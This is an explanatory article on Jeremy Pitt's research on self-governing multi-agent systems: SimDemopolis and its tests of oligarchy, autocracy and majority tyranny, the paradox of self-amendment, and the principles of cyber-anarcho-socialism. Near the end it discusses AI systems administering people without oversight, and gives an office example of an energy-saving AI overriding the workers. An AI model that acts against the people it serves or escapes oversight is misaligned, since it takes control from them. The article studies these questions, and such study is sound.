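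Kurka, Pitt and Ober tried to apply the Athenian lessons in *Knowledge Management for Self-Organised Resource Allocation* (2019). They simulated three design principles for managing knowledge and reported robust results for how agents perceive fairness, allocate resources and punish offenders. These results support the algorithms rather than Ober's explanation of Athens, which rests on historical evidence.

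### Demopolis

In his 2017 book *Demopolis*, Ober asks what democracy needs before liberal values such as individual rights are added. He imagines a diverse community that wants security and prosperity without a tyrant. After the founding, its citizens agree on basic rules about participation, legislation and entrenchment (making some rules especially hard to change), then use these rules to make and enforce their other laws. Ober calls the result Basic Democracy and argues that it can be stable, legitimate and effective.

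It also depends on civic education and civic dignity, the standing of citizens who are treated as equal and worthy participants in public decisions. Pitt, Mertzani and Ober (2025), in *Self-governing systems*, write that tricking people into decisions they would not have made if they had known the facts undermines this dignity. They regard dignity as a threshold that a system should meet, because it is unclear how to measure how far a political act raises or lowers it.

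In a talk abstract, Pitt describes Basic Democracy as a stable platform on which a community can build distributive justice. It doesn't guarantee fair shares, because citizens can vote for a bad allocation even without a tyrant.

In 2018 Pitt and Ober turned the thought experiment into a simulation called SimDemopolis. Its agents belong to a social network, play rounds of the public goods game and occasionally vote on their rules. In *Constitutional Choice* (2024), Pitt and Mertzani describe tests of three dangers: rule by a few, rule by one and tyranny of the majority.

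### The iron law of oligarchy

In 1911 the sociologist Robert Michels formulated the iron law of oligarchy, which holds that a small group comes to rule any organisation, even one founded as a democracy. Ober's remedy is to give all citizens a duty to share in making, judging and enforcing the rules. SimDemopolis interprets this as an equal share of the offices and measures equality with the Gini index.

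Agents can get round such a rule if many refuse to take office, which leaves a few to govern by default, or if office-holders deliberately keep power by refusing to resign. Pitt and Ober simulated a minor-claims procedure for settling such violations. They found that more connections between agents created more opportunities for misconduct but also made it easier to notice. They also concluded that the Gini index is a limited guide to whether power is really shared.

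In the hardest test, the best-connected agent kept reappointing itself as director and gave the other offices to its contacts. The participation rule could not prevent or correct this. The other citizens needed enough connections among themselves to detect it, as in the clique experiment. Pitt and Mertzani also recommend civic education as a design principle, but the simulation did not test it as a remedy.

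For the risk of autocracy, SimDemopolis used a game in which citizens delegate authority to a representative and can later revoke it. The first number is the representative's payoff and the second is the citizens':

| | Citizens revoke | Citizens do not revoke |
|---|---|---|
| Representative breaks the rules | 0, 1 | 5, 0 |
| Representative obeys the rules | −3, −3 | 1, 2 |

If the citizens always notice a violation, they do better to dismiss the representative, so the representative does better to obey and receive a payoff of 1 instead of 0. If they notice only sometimes, the representative does better on average by breaking the rules when the chance of going unnoticed exceeds one in five. The power to dismiss a leader therefore gives badly informed citizens only weak protection.

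### Rules that can rewrite themselves

A group that can change all its rules can also change the rules about changing rules. Suppose a village lets a simple majority change any rule, including the majority rule itself, and a majority decides that from now on only the chair may change the rules. The new rule gets its authority from the rule it contradicts and replaces. The philosopher Peter Suber called this the paradox of self-amendment.

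Pitt and Mertzani give an example from the "Republic of Absurdistan", where an Act of Parliament lets a minister make regulations but forbids using them to impose taxes. The same Act allows the regulations to modify the Act, so the minister could first delete that ban.

*Knowledge management processes and design principles for self-governing socio-technical systems* (Pitt, Ober and Diaconescu, 2017) describes a dilemma in which rules must be open enough for a group to adapt, but closed enough to stop a faction from using that freedom to take over.

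The remedy in SimDemopolis comes from Nomic, a game Suber invented in which players take turns changing the rules. Players can amend mutable rules directly, but must make an immutable rule mutable before they can amend it. SimDemopolis uses immutable rules to govern how citizens enact and repeal the mutable ones, so that a representative can't quietly rewrite the procedure.

A variant called MalDemopolis shows what can happen without this protection. All its agents dislike tyranny, but they belong to two opposed types, A and B, and the rule on citizenship can be changed. They first compete over goods that benefit only one type and then play an "elimination" game. Type A won 51 per cent of the time when the two types were equal in number, and 90 per cent of the time when it had a majority of 51 to 49. Its share of wins rose to 95 per cent when the quorum was raised from 0.6 to 0.66, so the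 higher quorum did not help the minority.

Pitt and Mertzani conclude that questions of citizenship should be separate from disputes over goods. The experiment is better evidence that a majority can vote a minority out than that this separation would prevent it. If a program makes citizenship impossible to change, such a vote is ruled out by construction. In a human community, even an immutable rule is a convention that people can break.

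In *Towards Computational Comparative Politics*, Pitt, Kurka and Ober claim that rules on legislation and entrenchment can "mitigate" the risks of oligarchy, autocracy and majority tyranny. That is a reasonable reading of the simulations, but mitigating these risks falls well short of solving them. In 2025, Pitt, Mertzani and Ober still listed the iron law of oligarchy and unrestricted self-modification among the problems facing self-governing systems. Entrenchment also has a drawback, because a community that can't change its citizenship rule can't correct one that was unjust from the start.

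## What cyber-anarcho-socialism means and how the book was received

Five months after the book came out, Pitt explained its subtitle in *The Principles of Cyber–Anarcho–Socialism* (2022), an essay in *IEEE Technology and Society Magazine*, which he edited. He sets out what democratic government needs in order to work, then gives ten principles for designing digital systems. The essay contains no algorithms, and most of its examples come from British and American politics.

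### Five preconditions for democracy

Pitt thinks that a working democracy depends on:

1. Civic dignity, in Ober's sense: citizens take part in public decisions as equals.
2. Confluent values: citizens share values so closely linked that damage to one damages them all. Pitt takes three from Ober: security, prosperity and the avoidance of tyranny.
3. Epistemic diversity: citizens know different things, and the community makes use of this.
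4. Accessible education: everybody can learn how the community governs itself and why they should take part.
5. Legitimate consent: people agree to their form of government, and their agreement is informed, meaningful and revocable.

Pitt's account of epistemic diversity relies partly on Friedrich Hayek, an economist best known for criticizing socialist planning. Hayek argued that the knowledge needed to allocate resources is scattered among many people and partly contradictory, so a central authority cannot collect it all. A ministry that set the evening ration for every energy village, for example, wouldn't know which of them had just had a cloudy afternoon. Pitt adds that information is lost on its way up a hierarchy and that the orders coming down may not suit local conditions, so the "socialism" in his subtitle does not mean a planned economy.

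Education matters because a democracy has to outlast its founders. In the communities Ostrom studied, later generations kept up rules they had not helped write. Following the philosopher John Dewey, Pitt says that education turns newcomers into members who can maintain such rules.

Consent has the most demanding definition. People can only give informed consent if they know the relevant facts, which takes education and honest leaders. Meaningful consent involves more than voting every four or five years. If consent is revocable, people can criticise, protest or leave, and nobody can later deny that they withdrew it. Pitt applies this condition to every form of government, including the hierarchies people accept at work or at a university.

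Civic dignity is the hardest of the five to apply. Tricking citizens into a decision damages their dignity, and Pitt gives the Athenian expedition to Sicily and the 2016 Brexit referendum as examples. But the losers of a close vote can nearly always say that the winners were misled. Pitt offers no test for distinguishing a deceived electorate from one that made an unwelcome choice, and a designer would need one to protect dignity.

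### The three parts of the name

Pitt does not divide his ten principles among the parts of the name, but most of them fit under anarchy or socialism.

| Part of the name | Principle | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| Anarchy | No ruler | Members keep only those rules that can justify themselves |
| Anarchy | Rule of law | Everybody accepts the same limits on power |
| Anarchy | Polycentricity and subsidiarity | Many bodies make decisions, each as close as possible to where the decision takes effect |
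| Anarchy | Legitimacy | Government has the consent of the governed |
| Socialism | Interdependence | People recognise that their freedom depends on what others do |
| Socialism | Public property | The community owns what it needs in order to function |
| Socialism | A different economic system | The digital economy stops depending on surveillance, rent and online influence |
| Socialism | Accessible education | Privatisation and political control do not restrict learning |
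| Both | Human dignity | Citizens choose with dignity, and officials hold office with dignity |
| Both | No "othering" | People with different opinions keep the same rights |

Pitt uses "anarchy" in its original Greek sense of having no ruler. An anarchist community can have many rules, as long as its members keep examining them and can change those they cannot justify. He distinguishes this from the anti-state ideology of "sovereign individuals" because his version depends on voluntary association and equal participation.

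Some experimental evidence suggests that people can enforce rules without a ruler. Ruan and Zhang cite laboratory experiments by Ostrom and colleagues in which groups shared a common resource. Efficiency was 37 per cent when participants could not communicate, and 97 to 100 per cent when they could talk repeatedly and impose sanctions of their own. They also cite a 2025 replication in which language-model agents reached 100 per cent with agreements backed by sanctions but failed when they could only talk.

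Pitt describes the rule of law as a trick of the mind. People act as if an unchangeable outside authority governed them, although they know that they made the law and can amend it. The law also works only if peers enforce it. For example, a resident of an energy village might tell a neighbour that the rules forbid a second washing load, even though both know that they adopted those rules last spring.

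The socialist principles concern ownership and mutual dependence. Pitt distinguishes personal property from private property that the whole group needs to function, and he wants only the second to be owned in common. In an energy village, residents would keep their own washing machines but own the battery together. In digital life, he applies this to the means of social coordination. Non-profit trusts could run software for organising meetings, conferences or charitable donations as a public service, without advertising, data collection or excessive executive pay.

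"Cyber" describes where the principles apply, which Pitt intends to be groups of software agents, groups of people and mixtures of the two. But education, dignity and othering matter only where people are involved. In a system made up entirely of software, the principles that still apply are mostly about rules, consent and shared resources, which is close to what Ostrom's principles already cover.

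### What Pitt opposes

Pitt's main targets are surveillance capitalism, in which companies profit from data about people's behaviour, and rentier capitalism, in which they profit from owning something that others have to use. He borrows the philosopher Michel Foucault's 1975 phrase "calculated technology of subjection" and proposes a technology of self-determination in its place. Pitt accepts that digital platforms could be good places for citizens' assemblies, but in practice many have optimised for engagement. Sensational material gets the most views, so the algorithms recommend more and more of it.

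Pitt had already attacked "techno-feudalism" in a September 2020 editorial. The term describes an economy in which people depend on big technology companies much as serfs depended on a lord. The editorial starts from the "iron triangle" of defence spending, in which politicians approve money for the military, the military spends it on contractors, and the contractors use some of it to lobby the politicians. Its title extends the idea to a "BigTech–Academia–Parliamentary Complex".

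Pitt and Mertzani returned to the subject in the last lecture of their 2024 course. They quote the anarchist writer Murray Bookchin, who hoped that technological abundance would provide the material basis for liberation, and warn that it could instead lead to a government with complete control. They see the problem as an unfair distribution of power, and ask how societies got stuck with hierarchies that, according to the anthropologist David Graeber and the archaeologist David Wengrow, were never inevitable.

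### Does the name fit the algorithms?

Almost no one has published criticism of the political framing. The closest is the P2P Foundation commentator's remark, about an earlier paper, that Pitt and his co-authors had not worked out how to engineer a digital commons. No critic seems to have compared the 2022 essay with the algorithms in detail, but doing so reveals several difficulties.

The head in the 2012 model allocates the resource, punishes offenders and hears their appeals, which is a lot of power in a system that is supposed to have no ruler. Pitt could reply that the head is only an office, whose holder must follow the rules and the members' votes.

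The political theorist Thomas Swann gives some support to this reply in *Anarchism and Cybernetics*, a chapter of his book *Anarchist Cybernetics* (2020). He uses the Occupy protests to argue that groups that reject hierarchy can still have a functional hierarchy, in which some tasks coordinate others. Both writers connect anarchism with self-organisation, but Pitt starts from the problem of coordinating software, while Swann starts from protest movements and, as he told Loughborough University, wants to develop anarchism as a theory of organisation.

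The 2012 model does less well on consent. The agents' votes are meaningful because they decide the sharing method at every step, and the agents vote knowing how full the pool is. However, the seven settings that can change during a run do not include who is head or how to remove that agent. Later models come closer to Pitt's standard. Dissatisfied agents could leave in the fairness experiments, and citizens could dismiss a representative in SimDemopolis. For people, leaving can be difficult. A household that quits an energy village loses the shared battery and may have no other village to join, so it could find its consent hard to revoke even if the rules let it leave.

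It is also unclear what justifies a rule. In the algorithms, the members usually test a rule by voting on it, but a vote only shows that the rule has support. In MalDemopolis, a majority of 51 to 49 usually eliminated the minority. Pitt would certainly reject that outcome. The essay warns against equating "more than half" with democracy, and the principles on dignity and othering forbid treating opponents as less than people. But a program can't apply those principles until somebody turns them into rules, and then the community has to decide whether a majority may change those rules.

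The economic principle is the least developed of the ten. Pitt calls for an alternative to the present system without saying what it would be. A public trust that ran meeting software would still need money for servers and some way of choosing which services to build. Pitt also dismisses the idea that taxes "pay" for public services as a misrepresentation of macroeconomics, but his view is contested and he gives it only one sentence in brackets. Ostrom's research doesn't require a new economic system. The Swiss villagers she described shared their mountain pastures but owned their cows and plots of land.

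An engineer could use the algorithms without accepting the politics. A private firm could use Rescher's claims to rank its departments' programs and let them vote on how to share a cluster of processors, while the shareholders kept the processors and the profits. *A Society of Researchers* (2026) similarly separates ownership from allocation. In that design, AI research agents propose projects, and independent review of the proposals determines how to divide a fixed computing budget held by a human.

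The firm could not offer its agents self-government in Pitt's sense, because its owners could overrule or switch off the institution whenever they liked. That power is contrary to Ostrom's principle that outside authorities should respect a group's right to organise. The politics therefore matters for who controls the system, even though the allocation algorithms work without it. The experiments provide little support for the politics, because they compared rules for sharing a resource but did not compare common ownership with private ownership.

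### Reviews, citations and teaching

No published review of the book has been found. *Books reviewed, by author*, the review index of the *Journal of Artificial Societies and Social Simulation*, lists no book by Pitt, though the journal has reviewed books on closely related subjects, including *Agent-Based Modelling of Socio-Technical Systems* and a study of the commons that Ostrom co-wrote. The lack of reviews is evidence that the book attracted little attention, but it is not evidence about the book's quality.

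Crossref, a registry of citations between scholarly works, listed 20 citations of the book in February 2026, a modest number for a book more than four years old. Probably fewer than 20 came from outside researchers, because the total does not separate Pitt's own citations from other people's. Pitt, Mertzani and Ober cite the book in their 2025 paper, and *Social Deliberation vs. Social Contracts in Self-Governing Voluntary Organisations*, which also cites it, appears to come from Pitt's group.

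The subtitle does not seem to have attracted many political readers. Venner, who found Pitt while searching for research on multi-agent systems, wrote in January 2025 that he had not seen the work mentioned in writing on digital socialism, cyber-communism or democratic economic planning. This is one blogger's impression, and he had read only part of the first chapter, but it is plausible because the publisher aims the book at students of computer science and artificial intelligence.

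Engineers who build language-model agents have also made little use of the older research on agent societies, according to *A Society of Researchers*. Ruan and Zhang cite a 2024 survey of 52 designs for groups of these agents, in which 68 per cent either let one agent decide or used simple plurality voting. None used a method that always picks the option that beats every other in pairwise votes, when one exists. The neglect of Pitt's book is part of this wider pattern, and the problems it covers have become more practical since 2021.

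The work is also taught to students. Imperial College London says that those on the 2024 summer school course learn to specify learning and reasoning algorithms and program social simulators, alongside the political theory. Pitt's graduate student Matthew Scott was developing a framework for building self-organising systems in the programming language Go, though Venner saw little recent activity on it.

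### From self-organisation to power over people

In the 2024 course, Pitt and Mertzani present an "architecture of re-empowerment", which gives the socialist part of the name a more technical form. A community could download a platform, host its own copy and add the features it wanted, so it would not have to rent its means of coordination from a large company. The architecture also includes a system in which people and generative AI propose new rules together. Users then simulate the rules to see their short-term and long-term effects before deciding whether to adopt them. Pitt and Mertzani suggest using it for citizens' assemblies and conflict resolution, but they report no trials.

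*Software Engineering and Society Engineering for Self-organising Multi-agent Systems*, a chapter by Pitt, Scott and colleagues (2025), is also about the connection between programming and institutional design. It appeared in a collection of essays for the computer scientist Wolfgang Reif's 65th birthday.

In their 2025 paper *Self-governing systems*, Pitt, Mertzani and Ober describe the 2021 book as research on software agents that manage themselves and on people who organise with the help of computers. They now expect AI systems to advise, supervise and administer people, possibly without any outside oversight. Choosing good rules is still important, but their main concern has become how people and AI systems acquire, use, transfer and give up power.

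One example from Pitt, Mertzani and Ober is a shared office where an AI system meant to save energy turns off the lights and heating, and the workers keep turning them back on because they want to see and stay warm. Pitt, Mertzani and Ober call AI systems agents because these systems make choices, but don't call them persons because they have no will or rights. In their view, human values take priority as long as that remains true, so they would side with the workers if the only conflict were between people and a machine.

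In a real office, the landlord may have set the energy target. The conflict would then be between the landlord and the workers, and giving priority to human values would not settle it. Pitt, Mertzani and Ober recognise the general problem when they ask whether an AI system works for the people inside a community or for somebody outside it. They expect the system to have the values its developers built in.

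People can also lose power without anybody taking it from them. If a computer chooses the available options, its users can only pick from the list. They may also defer to a system they believe is more intelligent than they are. Contact between people may weaken too, such as when students use language models to write to their professors and the professors use language models to summarise the emails. But removing the AI would not make everyone equal. The paper cites research that found people with more education, time and connections came to dominate participatory budgeting, in which residents decide how to spend public money.

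*Self-governing systems* is a conceptual paper and doesn't include an algorithm for keeping people in charge. Pitt, Mertzani and Ober think a government could conceivably make an AI system a legal person, as governments already do with companies, and even a citizen. They leave open what part AI should play in writing a community's basic rules, and warn that its involvement could be unsafe. The role given to AI affects even simple matters such as voting. Every member had one vote in the 2012 simulation, but if a community of people and AI agents used the same rule, a resident who ran a hundred agents could control a hundred votes.
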